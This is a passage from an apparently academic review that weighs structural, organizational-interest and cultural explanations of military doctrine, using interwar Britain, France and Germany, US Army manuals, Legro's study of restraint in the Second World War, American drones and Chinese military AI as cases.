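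Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) gives the politicians less credit. By 1937 the RAF had built the command, communications and warning arrangements that an air defense needs, and these made radar easy to integrate when it arrived. The dates support Rosen on the air defense system, since the decision to build the radar chain and the trials at Biggin Hill both came before Inskip's intervention. The evidence on fighter numbers supports Posen, because the Air Staff would have bought fewer. Dowding also does not look much like a maverick in 1935, when he held one of the most senior posts in the service.

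Some of the RAF's groundwork dated from the First World War and the early 1920s, when Britain was fairly safe. This work still fits the structural explanation because it was also a response to a possible threat, although a much milder one. London had been bombed in 1917, and in 1923 the government planned a larger home air force because it was uneasy about the size of France's.

### German armored warfare

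Germany's situation in the 1930s met nearly every condition for an offensive doctrine. Hitler wanted territory, Germany had potential enemies to its east and west, and it was likely to lose a long war against a coalition with more money and raw materials. In Posen's account, many senior officers were slow to accept independent tank formations, and Hitler's support helped Heinz Guderian, the maverick in this case, get them. Germany formed its first three armored divisions in 1935. Ten of them led the attack in the west in May 1940.

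Historians such as James Corum and Robert Citino trace the methods back to the 1920s, when Hans von Seeckt was training an army that the Treaty of Versailles had limited to 100,000 men and forbidden to own tanks. Guderian's reputation as a lone pioneer owes a good deal to his own memoirs. If Corum and Citino are right, Hitler gave the army resources and an opportunity to use ideas that its officers had largely worked out already. A small army surrounded by stronger ones had good reason to look for a way to win quickly, so this account still fits a structural explanation, but it does not fit the claim that civilians have to force officers to innovate.

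### Posen's verdict

Posen found balance-of-power theory more useful than organization theory. It can explain why three militaries chose different doctrines, which the desire for autonomy and resources that all militaries share cannot explain by itself. It also better explains the timing, since the British and German changes both sped up after the danger of war had grown. But he needed organization theory to explain what civilians had to overcome and what militaries do when civilians are not paying attention.

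Three countries in one period are a narrow base for a general theory. Gallo adds that the period was unusually inventive because armies were developing weapons they had first tried between 1914 and 1918. He also finds little support for Posen's mechanism in the United States, where strong civilian control should make intervention easy to find. He counts four major civilian interventions in the US military in about a hundred years. Three, including the laws that created the Department of Defense and strengthened its joint commands, changed how the forces were organized. Only President Kennedy's campaign for counterinsurgency in the 1960s aimed to change doctrine, and it failed.

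### Copying the winner

Outside pressure can also lead states to copy one another. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist who gave balance-of-power theory its modern form, argued in 1979 that states compete somewhat as firms do. A state that fights badly may lose territory or its independence, so the others study the most successful state and copy its weapons and methods. After Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, for example, Japan replaced its French military advisers with a German one.

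The US Army copied the French, the British, the Germans and the Russians in turn, according to Miller. His most striking case is the 1941 manual. The 1939 edition had only hinted at mechanized warfare, but after Germany had beaten one European army after another, the Americans wrote a new doctrine based largely on German methods, tested it in large maneuvers in the southeastern states and used it to train millions of soldiers. Miller stresses that Germany had not yet threatened the United States directly, so the Army was reacting to what the Germans could do. The case is weaker evidence for this than he suggests, because by 1941 President Roosevelt had made clear that he would support Germany's enemies, and American officers could see that they might soon have to fight.

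Imitation and balancing can lead to different doctrines. A state that balances will choose what suits its own position, so neighbors with different problems should end up with different doctrines. If states mainly imitate, their doctrines should grow alike, even where the winner's methods suit them badly. A small country with mountains on its frontier, for example, has little use for massed tanks, even if they worked well in northern France. Imitation also requires a recent war with a clear winner, and soldiers can draw the wrong lessons from one, as the French observers of the Russo-Japanese War arguably did.

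### Can officers change without civilians?

In a 1993 book on Soviet doctrine after Stalin, the American political scientist Kimberly Zisk found that officers watch how their rivals plan to fight and may change their own doctrine in response, without waiting for an order. In the 1960s NATO adopted Flexible Response, a strategy of trying to meet a Soviet attack with conventional forces before using nuclear weapons. Soviet officers, who had been preparing for a war that would be nuclear from the start, now had to consider one that might begin with conventional weapons. According to Gallo's account of Zisk's findings, the change in Soviet doctrine did not depend on civilian intervention. Soviet civilians who did take part in such changes were most effective when they built coalitions with officers.

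Gallo objects that some of what Zisk calls doctrine is really strategy or war planning. Even so, Zisk's evidence poses a problem for Posen, who expects officers to avoid the uncertainty that change brings. When the other side adopts a new doctrine, keeping the old one becomes uncertain too. Zisk's work strengthens the claim that outside threats drive doctrine, while weakening the claim that civilians are needed to change it.

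Rosen goes further, arguing that politicians can speed up a peacetime innovation but rarely start one. In his account, respected senior officers notice a broad change in the kind of war their country may have to fight. They develop a new idea of how to win it, work out which tasks that requires, and create a career path that lets officers who are good at those tasks reach high rank. Admiral William Moffett did this for American naval aviation between the wars. The US Navy knew little about Japan's plans, but it knew that a Pacific war would mean fighting far from its bases, and its war games suggested what aircraft carriers could do there.

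Promotions matter most. A president can order an army to take guerrilla warfare seriously, as Kennedy did, but the army decides who becomes a general, and ambitious officers noticed that counterinsurgency did little for their careers. Deborah Avant, another political scientist whose work Gallo discusses, also blames American institutions. The president commanded the Army but Congress controlled its budget, so neither could easily make it obey. Rosen also doubts that mavericks help. Billy Mitchell, who campaigned publicly for American air power in the 1920s, drew attention to it but probably hardened the resistance of the officers he needed to persuade.

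Rosen's process is slow because junior officers need many years to reach the top. *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014), a post on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog, calls the pace of such changes generational. Germany went from hidden rearmament to war in about six years. Officers may well reform themselves when a danger develops over decades, but still need civilians to hurry them when it develops over a few years. Britain's experience fits this, since the RAF had the parts of an air defense system but the cabinet had to make it a priority.

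In a 2016 article that Gallo quotes, Posen suggests that militaries shape doctrine to fit what civilians seem to want, partly to avoid interference. If so, civilians may influence doctrine without intervening. This is plausible, but it makes Posen's earlier claim harder to test, because a change without visible intervention no longer counts against it. To keep the claim testable, researchers would need letters or minutes showing that officers were worried about intervention at the time.

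### One threat, several reasonable doctrines

The main weakness of the structural explanation is that a state's situation often leaves it several reasonable choices. In 1936 Britain faced one obvious danger, and both bombers and fighters were reasonable responses to it. If no defense could stop bombers, as Baldwin and many others believed, the threat of retaliation was the best protection. Radar and the budget did more to settle the choice between bombers and fighters than any change in the threat, which was growing throughout.

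Germany before 1914 had a similar choice. Having enemies on two sides is a reason to attack one of them quickly, but the elder Moltke had responded to the same situation with a defensive plan. The conditions in the table can also conflict, as they did for interwar France, which had exposed allies in eastern Europe but needed the support of a cautious Britain. The theory gives no rule for which condition should count for more, so analysts may be tempted to choose afterward whichever one fits what the state did.

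Waltz meant his theory to explain broad patterns among states, not the decisions of any one of them. It still implies that a state in serious danger is unlikely to keep a doctrine that everyone can see has failed, and that a small state is unlikely to plan the conquest of a large one. Within those limits, as Miller puts it, "when the system is indeterminate, internal features can surface". Those features include the organizational interests that Posen and Van Evera describe and officers' beliefs about the right way to fight.

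## How would an army's culture shape doctrine?

In a chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (Katzenstein, 1996), Elizabeth Kier argues that what an army sees as its interest depends on its officers' beliefs, so two armies that want the same things may choose opposite doctrines. These beliefs also settle questions that outside threats leave open. Her main case is the French army, which for most of the 1920s planned to attack Germany and from 1929 planned to wait for Germany to attack.

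### Interests that fit either doctrine

Kier argues, against the interest explanation, that defensive doctrines can also give an army money, autonomy, prestige and predictability. If she is right, we cannot predict which doctrine an army will choose from knowing what it wants.

Predictability is her clearest example. French doctrine in the 1930s called for a "methodical battle", in which units kept to a strict timetable and senior commanders controlled each step. It left about as little room for improvisation as Schlieffen's plan did. Posen himself thinks the French army adopted this doctrine partly because it reduced uncertainty, so he uses the same motive to explain attack in one army and defense in another. He could reply that a defender's timetable is less reliable than an attacker's, because it works only if the enemy advances at the speed the planners expected. That gives officers a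 good reason to prefer the offensive, but the French army still chose a defensive doctrine.

The other interests are just as ambiguous. An army can ask for money to build forts as well as tanks, and the French Parliament voted nearly three billion francs for the Maginot Line in January 1930. Posen expects an offensive doctrine to keep diplomats out of military planning, but Kier thinks a foreign ministry is more likely to interfere with a plan to invade a neighbor than with a plan to hold the frontier. She also points out that French airmen fought bitterly for independence from the army but supported strategic bombing only half-heartedly, though that offensive mission could have justified their independence. The RAF won its independence fairly easily and stayed devoted to bombing long afterward.

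Kier adds that militaries sometimes pass up the chance to grow. In 1936 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, asked for nine billion francs, and the left-wing Popular Front government gave him five billion more than he requested. This example is weaker than her logical objection, because a general may ask for less than he wants if he doubts that the factories can fill his orders or expects the treasury to refuse.

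### From politics to doctrine

Kier defines an organization's culture as the "basic assumptions, values, norms, beliefs, and formal knowledge that shapes collective understandings". In an army, these include beliefs about how to fight and the army's place in society. Officers may think courage wins battles or that firepower does, and they may model themselves on heroic leaders or on business managers. They absorb these beliefs through academies, ceremonies and years of working together. AI systems would need some substitute for these influences.

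Her point is that armies differ, so she does not mean a "military mind" that all soldiers share. She does not mean national character either, because military training can displace what recruits learned at home. Mansoor and Murray, in *The Culture of Military Organizations* (2019), add that culture grows slowly and that members often act on it without noticing. They think even a catastrophic defeat may change it very little, but it does change. Nelson's captains at Trafalgar in 1805 were expected to act on their own initiative, while their successors at Jutland in 1916 showed almost none. The Royal Navy was so embarrassed by Jutland that it reformed itself before the next war.

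Politicians first set limits on the army, such as how long conscripts will serve, usually based on who could use the army inside the country. The army's culture then determines which doctrines seem possible within those limits.

Politicians pay more attention to foreign threats when they agree about the army's role at home. British parties broadly agreed about it, while French parties disagreed and each worried about what the army might do in its rivals' hands. Kier therefore expects that, compared with France, British decisions about the army reflected the outside world more closely and the army's own culture had more influence over its doctrine.

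### One-year conscripts in France

The French right remembered the workers' revolt of 1848 and the Paris Commune of 1871, and wanted an army that would put down the next uprising. It feared that short-service conscripts would side with the rebels. Horace de Choiseul told Parliament that a man with one year's service could use his weapons but "has not learned to obey". The left feared that soldiers who spent years in barracks would come to identify with their officers and might help them overthrow the republic, so it wanted an army of citizens who served briefly and went home.

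French parties of the left and center won the 1924 election and cut military service to one year in 1928. According to Kier, their reasons had nothing to do with Germany, Britain or the countries allied with France in the east. A structural theorist could answer that Germany was still largely disarmed, so French politicians were free to focus on domestic dangers. But the left still opposed longer service on domestic grounds in 1934, after Hitler had come to power, when the Socialist leader Léon Blum warned that it would endanger republican liberties.

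The army opposed the one-year law but then had to plan around it. Its officers believed that soldiers needed years of training before they could attack, especially with modern equipment. General Maxime Weygand doubted that a militia could handle such equipment, and Marshal Philippe Pétain called a professional army "above all an offensive instrument". In 1929 the army's war plans became clearly defensive.

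Kier argues that the army could have chosen an offensive doctrine. It had money and knew what the Germans were doing, and the politicians left doctrine to the generals. Throughout the 1920s it intended to advance into Germany and cut the country in two. Several generals wanted fortifications that would free troops for this attack, and Marshal Ferdinand Foch warned that a continuous line would be a "Wall of China". This history is also evidence against the popular view that the slaughter at Verdun in 1916 had taught French officers never to attack. Kier thinks the army chose defense for other reasons and then used the memory of Verdun to justify it.

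Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, tried to restore the offensive in the 1930s. He proposed an armored force of 100,000 professionals, each serving six years. He knew that the left would never accept a professional force, but he would not entrust the tanks to conscripts. His superiors agreed with him about conscripts but rejected the plan, partly because it would have taken the best soldiers out of the main army. In 1936 he asked the politician Paul Reynaud for help. This scandalized his fellow officers, and the following year the high command dropped him from the promotion list. He resembled the mavericks in Posen's theory, but civilian support made his position worse.

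### Conscription, Britain or the Rhineland?

Posen attributes the same doctrine to France's need for allies. France was too weak to defeat Germany alone and wanted Britain to share the burden. An offensive doctrine might have made France look like the aggressor and discouraged Britain from helping, so France chose a defensive one.

Kier finds no evidence that anyone in Paris or London worried about how an offensive doctrine would look. She also points out that France was often willing to annoy Britain, for example by occupying Germany's Ruhr region in 1923. The Ruhr is fairly weak evidence, because the occupation went badly and may have taught the French to be more careful. Kier also asks why France kept offensive plans until 1929 if it wanted to reassure Britain, which is harder to answer. Finally, she notes that the French meant to draw the Germans into Belgium so that Britain would feel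 threatened. This hardly suggests that France wanted to seem harmless, but it does support Posen's broader claim that France planned around British help.

German power does not explain the timing either. France changed its plans four years before Hitler took power and six years before Germany brought back conscription. French weakness was also compatible with more than one doctrine. In the early 1920s an official report argued that France had to attack because Germany, with more people and industry, would win a long war. A decade later, planners cited the same weakness to argue that France had to defend until its allies arrived.

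A different outside change does fit the date. In August 1929 France agreed to withdraw its troops from the Rhineland by the following June, about five years earlier than the Treaty of Versailles required. After the withdrawal, a French offensive would have to start from France instead of from German soil. The dates therefore cannot show whether the withdrawal or the conscription law had more influence, so the army's own explanation matters. Kier reports that the army repeatedly linked the change in doctrine to shorter service. This favors her account, although officers who resented the law had a motive to blame it.

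In 1932 Weygand wrote that the army had been transformed on the day France adopted service of less than two years. France went back to two years in 1935, because low birth rates during the First World War had left it short of recruits, but the doctrine stayed defensive. This is awkward for Kier, who could reply that in wartime most of the army would still be reservists, many with only a year's training. But if two-year service was not enough to make the army consider an offensive, it is hard to say what change in the law would have been.

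### Did the officers believe it?

A cultural explanation can easily become circular. If the only evidence that an army had a defensive culture is its defensive doctrine, the culture explains nothing. Katzenstein's *Alternative Perspectives on National Security* (1996) opens with Brian Barry's complaint that sociological explanations of politics suffer from "circularity and vacuousness".

Kier avoids the simplest version of this problem because the belief she relies on is about conscripts, and a researcher could discover it without knowing the army's doctrine. She recommends looking for an army's culture in academy courses, journals, internal letters, officers' life stories and ideas officers treat as taboo. She also lists training manuals, which are riskier evidence because an army often sets out its doctrine in them.

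The officers may still have been making excuses. All those Kier quotes on the failings of one-year conscripts wrote after 1929, when they could have been defending a decision the army had already made. She suspects that the appeals to Verdun were justifications of this kind.

Kier's best evidence comes from 1914. French intelligence reported that Germany would put reservists in its front line, but the high command dismissed the reports because it did not believe such troops could attack. It therefore underestimated the German offensive by twenty corps, or at least 680,000 men. No army benefits from such a mistake, and the French made it fifteen years before they adopted the doctrine she wants to explain. The high command had another reason to ignore the reports, because they threatened its plan of attack. But it kept its own reservists out of its active units, so its belief was probably sincere.

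Before 1914, as Snyder describes, the same belief had supported an offensive doctrine, which gave officers an argument for long service. By 1929 they had lost that argument, and the belief led them to a defensive doctrine. This is good evidence that the belief was distinct from the doctrine, but it also suggests that officers used the belief when it suited them. Kier herself says that the defensive doctrine was part of a package that let the army keep a small professional core, which it valued highly. She would answer that culture explains why French officers valued that core so much.

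Kier also has to show that the belief did not simply reflect the army's circumstances. At the Versailles negotiations in 1919, France and Britain both wanted to keep Germany weak, but they disagreed about which kind of army would do so. The French proposed to allow Germany only a conscript army, because they feared a small force of experienced professionals. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, objected that conscription would give Germany millions of trained men and insisted on a professional army.

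### The same recruits in different armies

Kier argues that the one-year law led to a defensive doctrine only because French officers held particular beliefs about conscripts. If so, an army with different beliefs would have responded to the same law differently. The best test would compare two armies that had similar recruits and faced similar dangers but held different beliefs.

France and Germany in 1914 are a fairly close comparison. Both had many reservists, but Joffre refused to put them in his active units, while the German army planned to use them like regular troops and did so successfully in the opening battles. Germany is also a useful comparison in the 1930s. It brought back conscription in 1935 with one year's service and doubled the term the next year, and its officers did not conclude that they had to stay on the defensive. But Hitler wanted territory and France did not, so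 the structural explanation also predicts this difference.

Comparing two services of one country removes that problem. In June 1944 the US Marine general Holland Smith, commanding the invasion of Saipan, dismissed the Army general Ralph Smith for not attacking aggressively enough. Both were fighting the same enemy on the same island, and Mansoor and Murray see the dismissal as a clash between a Marine culture that expects short, sharp battles and an Army culture that expects long campaigns. But the example is small, and how hard to press an attack is a question of tactics rather than doctrine. The two men's personalities may explain the dismissal as well as their services' cultures do.

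### The British army

Britain had the kind of army French officers wanted, one of long-serving volunteers. By French reasoning it should have been well suited to attack, but it too adopted a defensive doctrine. Evidently, professional armies do not always prefer the offensive.

The case is also difficult for the interest explanation. The army was the poorest of the three British services, so it had good reason to want a doctrine that would justify a larger budget. It had led the development of mechanized warfare in the 1920s, testing a mechanized force on Salisbury Plain in 1927. Neither the cabinet nor Parliament took much interest in its doctrine. Kier finds it hard to imagine a military in a better position to choose the offensive for its own benefit. But the army sidelined the officers who wanted to attack with massed tanks.

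*The Culture of the British Army, 1914–1945* (Mansoor and Murray, 2019) traces the army's habits to the nineteenth century, when its regiments were scattered across the empire as a kind of police force. Officers were loyal to their regiment and placed little value on the serious study of war. Such an army could be very brave and still take little interest in new ideas about using tanks in large formations.

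But the empire shaped the army's duties as well as its culture. Until early 1939 the government did not intend to send a large army to fight in Europe, and a garrison in India had little use for armored divisions. Officers who neglected massed tanks may simply have been preparing for the wars they expected. Kier is right that politicians did not write the army's doctrine, but their decisions about where the army would fight strongly influenced what it needed. In this case, the cultural and structural explanations predict nearly the same doctrine.

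The British and French armies had different recruits and different cultures, yet both chose defense. Comparing them shows that armies can come to a defensive doctrine in more than one way, but it cannot separate the effect of culture from the effect of recruits, or show what either army would have done with the other's culture.

Miller finds Kier's argument persuasive for France but thinks it fails for the United States, where the army has played little part in domestic politics and both parties have held similar views of it. Kier could reply that her theory groups such a country with Britain and predicts that the army's own culture will matter more there. Miller agrees that culture affects how the US Army turns civilian guidance into doctrine.

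### Did doctrine lose the campaign of 1940?

Kier attributes the French defeat to a doctrine that could not cope with the German attack. Porch (2000) disagrees in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*. He thinks the French and British armies lost because they failed to carry out their doctrine effectively, not because the doctrine itself was at fault.

Doctrine and execution are hard to separate in the French defeat of 1940. The Germans came through the Ardennes forest and broke the French line near Sedan while the main French and British armies were advancing into Belgium to meet the attack that Gamelin, the French commander, expected there. A more aggressive doctrine would not have put those armies in the right place. But after the Germans crossed the Meuse near Sedan on May 13, the local French commanders did not counterattack until the next morning. They were slow, and their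 doctrine had also taught them to wait until everything was ready.

Kier's main claim is about why France adopted its doctrine, and a doctrine's results do not show why it was adopted, so her claim survives even if Porch is entirely right. Porch's view does weaken her argument that culture kept officers from seeing a better doctrine, because there is less need to suppose this if the doctrine was reasonable for a country in France's position.

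Porch's later *France in the Age of Total War* (2022) describes a French military so divided by rivalries between and within the services that it struggled to agree on a coherent defense plan. An army this divided may not have had a single culture, and Kier's own evidence from the 1920s shows French generals arguing for years about forts and tanks. Her claim can still hold, because it requires them to have shared only the belief that conscripts could not carry out an armored offensive. De Gaulle and the superiors who rejected his plan agreed on that, though they disagreed about nearly everything else.

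### What does culture add to realism?

In *Culture Clash*, Desch (1998) reviewed the new cultural theories of security and concluded that they may usefully supplement realist theories but are unlikely to replace them. He wanted their supporters to test them on hard cases, where realism makes a clear prediction and cultural theories make a different one.

In *Isms and Schisms* (Duffield, Farrell and colleagues, 1999), an exchange of letters with Desch, John Duffield replied that he thought Desch was applying a double standard, because realists had not tested their own theories on the hardest cases for them. For instance, some realists had predicted in the early 1990s that Germany and Japan would seek nuclear weapons, and neither had. In another letter, Theo Farrell responded to the complaint that culture is hard to define and measure. He pointed out that scholars also disagree about how to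 measure the effect of better weapons.

Duffield also noticed that Desch had conceded a lot. Desch accepted that culture may give the better explanation when a state is slow to respond to a change in its situation, when it acts against the pressures on it, and when those pressures do not favor any one policy. The Indian army may be an example of the first case. According to Kier, it began to drop the doctrine it inherited from the British only in the early 1980s, more than thirty years after independence transformed India's strategic position. France between the wars is an example of the third case if Kier is right that a weak state could sensibly have chosen either doctrine.

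Kier chose France because she thought it should have been an easy case for realism. The French knew who their enemy was, took the danger seriously and spent heavily on defense for twenty years. France is the kind of hard case for culture that Desch asked for only if realism predicts a different doctrine from the one France adopted, and Posen argues that realism predicts the same defensive doctrine. If he is right, France cannot show that culture explains doctrine better than realism does, however well Kier explains the officers' reasoning. Showing that requires cases in which the theories predict different things, which Jeffrey Legro looked for in his study of restraint in the Second World War.

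## How have the three explanations fared when tested on the same cases?

The table compares the claims of the three explanations to help find cases that can distinguish between them. Its middle columns largely follow a comparison by Miller, and the last column adds the evidence that would count against each explanation.

| Explanation | What is sought | Who decides | What makes doctrine change | What would count against it |
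|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Autonomy, money and prestige for the military | Military leaders, unless civilians overrule them | New technology, or a shock that officers can use to gain independence | A military freely chooses a doctrine that costs it money or independence |
| Cultural | A way of fighting that fits the military's idea of itself | Military leaders, within limits that politicians set | New limits, or experience that changes officers' beliefs | Militaries with different beliefs respond alike to the same situation |
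| Structural | Security for the state | Civilian leaders | A rival becomes more dangerous | A serious threat grows, but doctrine stays out of step with policy |

In both the interest and cultural explanations, military leaders are in charge and doctrine can drift away from government policy. Evidence of drift therefore counts against the structural explanation but doesn't show which of the other two is right.

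### Twelve editions of one Army manual

Miller, a serving US Army officer when he published his study, examined twelve editions of the Army's main manual on how to fight, from 1923 to 1993. He asked whether the doctrine in each edition was integrated with the government's defense policy or "divorced" from it. He compared his findings with the balance-of-power prediction that doctrine will follow policy when the threat is high and may drift from it when the threat is low.

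| Editions | Threat | Baseline prediction | Miller's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923, 1939, 1949, 1993 | Low | Divorced | Divorced |
| 1941, 1944, 1954, 1962, 1968 | High | Integrated | Integrated |
| 1976, 1982, 1986 | High | Integrated | Divorced |

The baseline was right about nine editions out of twelve, only two more than if it had predicted "divorced" every time. The organizational theories lead Miller to expect that separation whatever the threat.

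All the explanations allow for separation in the four low-threat editions, so these editions can't be used to decide which explanation is best. They do show what an army does when it faces little threat. The 1923 and 1939 editions still relied on the rifleman and even the horse cavalry. The 1949 edition repeated much of the 1944 one word for word, but dropped the air corps and added a small role for atomic weapons. In 1993, with the Soviet Union gone, the Army kept AirLand Battle, which had just worked well in Panama and the Persian Gulf. Miller attributes much of this to culture.

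Five of the eight high-threat editions support the structural explanation, but two of those five also suited the Army. In 1962, President Kennedy's Flexible Response gave the Army new missions after years in which it had trailed the Air Force and Navy in money and influence. In 1968, during the Vietnam War, Miller finds that threat, interest and culture all pushed doctrine toward policy. That leaves at most six editions that can distinguish between the explanations. Three of them (1941, 1944 and 1954) favor the structural explanation, and three (1976, 1982 and 1986) count against it.

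The 1954 edition is probably the most informative of the first three. President Eisenhower's policy was to deter the Soviet Union by threatening massive nuclear retaliation. Many Army leaders thought this too inflexible, but the Army still began to rewrite its doctrine for a nuclear battlefield. But it also had a selfish motive, since a nuclear role might help it compete with the Air Force for funds.

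Miller attributes the three failures to repeated changes in defense policy, whose focus moved over about twenty years from massive retaliation to Flexible Response, then to Vietnam, and then back to Europe. The Army had limited control over its size, budget and weapons but almost complete control over its doctrine, so it used doctrine to gain some certainty. General William DePuy was largely responsible for the 1976 edition, which drew on the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and aimed to win the first battle with firepower. A small group of officers then developed AirLand Battle, published in 1982, which relied more on maneuver and on striking Soviet reinforcements behind the front. Miller concludes that AirLand Battle shaped defense policy more than policy shaped it.

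In the 1970s and 1980s civilians left doctrine to the Army, even though the Soviet threat was plain. This fits poorly with Posen's argument that danger makes civilians intervene. Miller found little sign in any of the twelve cases that civilians took an interest in how the Army wrote its doctrine. They argued with the Army about bases, pay and weapons, but rarely told it how to fight.

### How firm is the count?

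The count depends heavily on what "divorced" means. Miller describes the 1976 doctrine as "fairly well integrated" with policy, though partly by accident, and says all three late editions "seem to match neatly with defense policy". He coded them as divorced because the Army developed them with little civilian guidance. If he had judged them only by their content, the baseline could have been right about all twelve. If he had applied the civilian-guidance test strictly to the earlier editions, the baseline might have been right about fewer than nine. He also admits that his placement of policy and doctrine on a scale of conflict is somewhat subjective. The result would be more reliable if a second scholar coded the same manuals independently.

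Theo Farrell has argued that published doctrine is a poor measure of what an army does in the field. Miller replies that before 1976 the manuals mostly recorded what units were already doing, while from 1976 they led changes in practice. If he is right, the manual's role changed in the same edition in which his baseline began to fail, so part of the apparent change in the Army's behavior may be a change in what its manuals measure.

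Studying one country also limits what Miller can show. The United States had no dangerous neighbors, faced a single main enemy for much of the period, and had an army that stayed out of domestic politics. Miller traces the Army's preference for the offensive to at least 1892, when the Army was tiny and had no major enemy. The preference lasted through conscription and the return to a volunteer force, so he thinks it comes from culture more than from a search for autonomy. A supporter of the interest explanation could answer that a tiny army has the most to gain from a doctrine that requires a large one. Choosing between these accounts would require studying a second army with similar interests and different traditions.

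### Submarines, bombers and gas

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) compares Britain and Germany. Between the wars, governments and the public had condemned three kinds of warfare as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Both countries entered the war wanting to avoid all three. The limits on submarines broke down within weeks and those on bombing later, but neither side used gas on the battlefield. Because all three cases come from the same war, differences in what was at stake cannot explain the different outcomes.

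Legro studies escalation, but he explains it by each service's beliefs about the right way to fight, which are close to what Snyder means by doctrine. Accidents occurred with all three weapons. Legro argues that a service that favored the weapon would treat an enemy's mistake as deliberate and ask for permission to respond in kind, while a service that did not would accept that the incident was an accident and hold back information that might lead to escalation.

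Legro tests this most closely on submarines. On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 sank the British passenger liner Athenia northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Hitler had ordered restraint because he hoped to avoid conflict with Britain and the United States, and the submarine command had repeated the order that day. Legro compares the sinking with two British incidents. In one, a British submarine sank another by mistake. In the other, a British submarine had a German liner in its sights but let it go because the rules forbade an attack without warning.

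Legro's rival theories make different predictions about these incidents:

- If accidents come only from the confusion of war, which Carl von Clausewitz called "friction", both navies should have been about equally likely to break the rules.
- If militaries simply want freedom to use the methods they have practiced, both navies should have escalated, since both had trained to torpedo ships.
- If fear of being attacked first drives escalation, neither should have done so, because a submarine risked little by waiting to identify a liner.
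- If culture matters most, the Germans should have broken the rules and the British should have kept them.

Only the last prediction was right. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, had trained his crews to attack trade aggressively and never miss an opportunity. They received instructions on how to follow the rules only on the eve of war. The Royal Navy, in contrast, thought little of submarine attacks on merchant shipping. Confusion also explains the Athenia sinking poorly, because the evening was clear and the U-30 came close enough to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns.

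Britain treated the sinking as intentional and took defensive measures, which German submariners then cited when they asked their superiors to lift the restrictions. By October 1939 Germany was attacking British shipping largely without limits. Britain did not do the same to German shipping until the following spring.

A structural theorist could reply that geography explains the difference between the two navies. Britain depended on imports by sea and Germany had few other ways to hurt it, so any German navy might have come to value attacks on trade. Any British navy would have had fewer targets. Legro's best evidence against this is that the U-30's captain acted against his government's strategy when he had little to gain. But he was one captain on the first evening of a war, and another might have waited.

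The other two cases, bombing and gas, separate the explanations less well. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake, and the RAF attacked Berlin the next night. That response would be expected from a service that had built its identity around bombing, but also from any country in Britain's position, since Britain had few other ways to strike Germany after the fall of France. Legro's theory requires that neither side's armed forces wanted to fight with gas. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari sank an American ship carrying mustard gas. The gas killed dozens of people, and the Allies tried to keep it secret. Legro's theory predicts such secrecy from forces that dislike a weapon, but forces that wanted to use gas and feared retaliation would also have had reason to hide it.

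Legro mostly sets aside strategic calculation in this article, because governments do not choose to have accidents. His results therefore favor culture over the interest explanation more clearly than over the structural one. They also do not settle where a service's beliefs come from, which a reviewer of Legro's book-length study, *Cooperation under Fire*, called a remaining challenge.

### American drones

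In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald ask why the United States has invested so heavily in remote-controlled aircraft, when its earlier unmanned weapons were mostly munitions such as mines and torpedoes. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, they reject explanations based on "capacity or structure" and argue that beliefs and service identities determined which weapons the country chose to develop.

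*The Hand Behind Unmanned* traces two beliefs in particular, that new technology was about to transform war and that unmanned weapons would save American lives. Andrew Marshall, who for decades ran the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, promoted the first among junior officers and civilians who later reached senior posts. The second gained support after the losses in Vietnam. Each service then judged the new systems by its own idea of its purpose. In a review, Carl Rhodes says the book shows that service culture was a greater barrier to unmanned systems than arguments about what they could do.

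This is good evidence that technology alone did not decide the matter. It is harder to say whether culture or interest did. An air force led by pilots may resist drones because its officers believe pilots win wars, or because drones threaten pilots' careers. Van Evera's account of obsolete skills predicts the second motive. The best evidence for culture would be a service that turned down unmanned weapons even though they would have brought it a larger budget and more senior posts.

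Outside threats also helped spread the beliefs. Marshall's office developed the idea of a military revolution partly by translating Soviet research on automation in the 1980s. If American officials came to believe in automation because they were studying a dangerous rival, the threat affected what they bought partly through this belief.

Rhodes thinks the book gives too little attention to what forces in the field needed. The Predator drone was not the most advanced system available, but it could watch an area for longer than crewed aircraft could, and the United States bought large numbers for its war on terror. More recently, Ukraine has often attacked with commercial drones or close copies of them. Rhodes suggests that culture and procurement rules matter more in peacetime, while practical need matters more in war. The attacks of September 11, 2001, are hard to classify as a case of belief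 or of practical need. Schneider and Macdonald include them in their history of how beliefs shaped the arsenal, but the attacks also led to wars in which forces needed constant surveillance.

### AI in the Chinese military

Elsa Kania's *Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs* (2021; abstract in Erickson 2021, *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf*) evaluates the main theories of military innovation in the case of China. Kania reports that Chinese military leaders expect war to change from an "informatised" form, built around information networks, to an "intelligentised" one, built around AI. They hope to use the change to catch up with the United States and overtake it.

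Much of this fits the structural explanation, including Waltz's claim that states study their strongest rival. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) finds that the United States has a central and unique role in shaping how Chinese strategists see military AI. But these strategists also learn from civilian AI. In 2016, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, a Chinese military journal summarized a workshop on what the match meant for command.

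Kania expects China to use AI differently from the United States because of its strategic culture, the character of its military organization and its operational needs. These reasons correspond roughly to the cultural, interest and structural explanations, so a difference between the two countries would not show which explanation was right. A country that is behind has a structural reason not to copy the leader, since it may do better by skipping the stage at which the leader is strongest. Chinese officers compare this to overtaking a car on a bend.

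The dissertation *China's Command Revolution* gives ideas a larger role and traces them to direction from senior leaders and discussion among strategic, military and scientific experts. It also finds that Chinese leaders balance political control against the autonomy they give commanders. This complicates the interest explanation, because an army under close party supervision has less freedom to pursue autonomy even if its officers want it.

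The evidence about China mostly concerns what officers and strategists write. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far China has integrated AI into its forces. Until someone can, the Chinese case is better evidence of what these writers expect than of the doctrine China's forces use.

### Which explanation works when?

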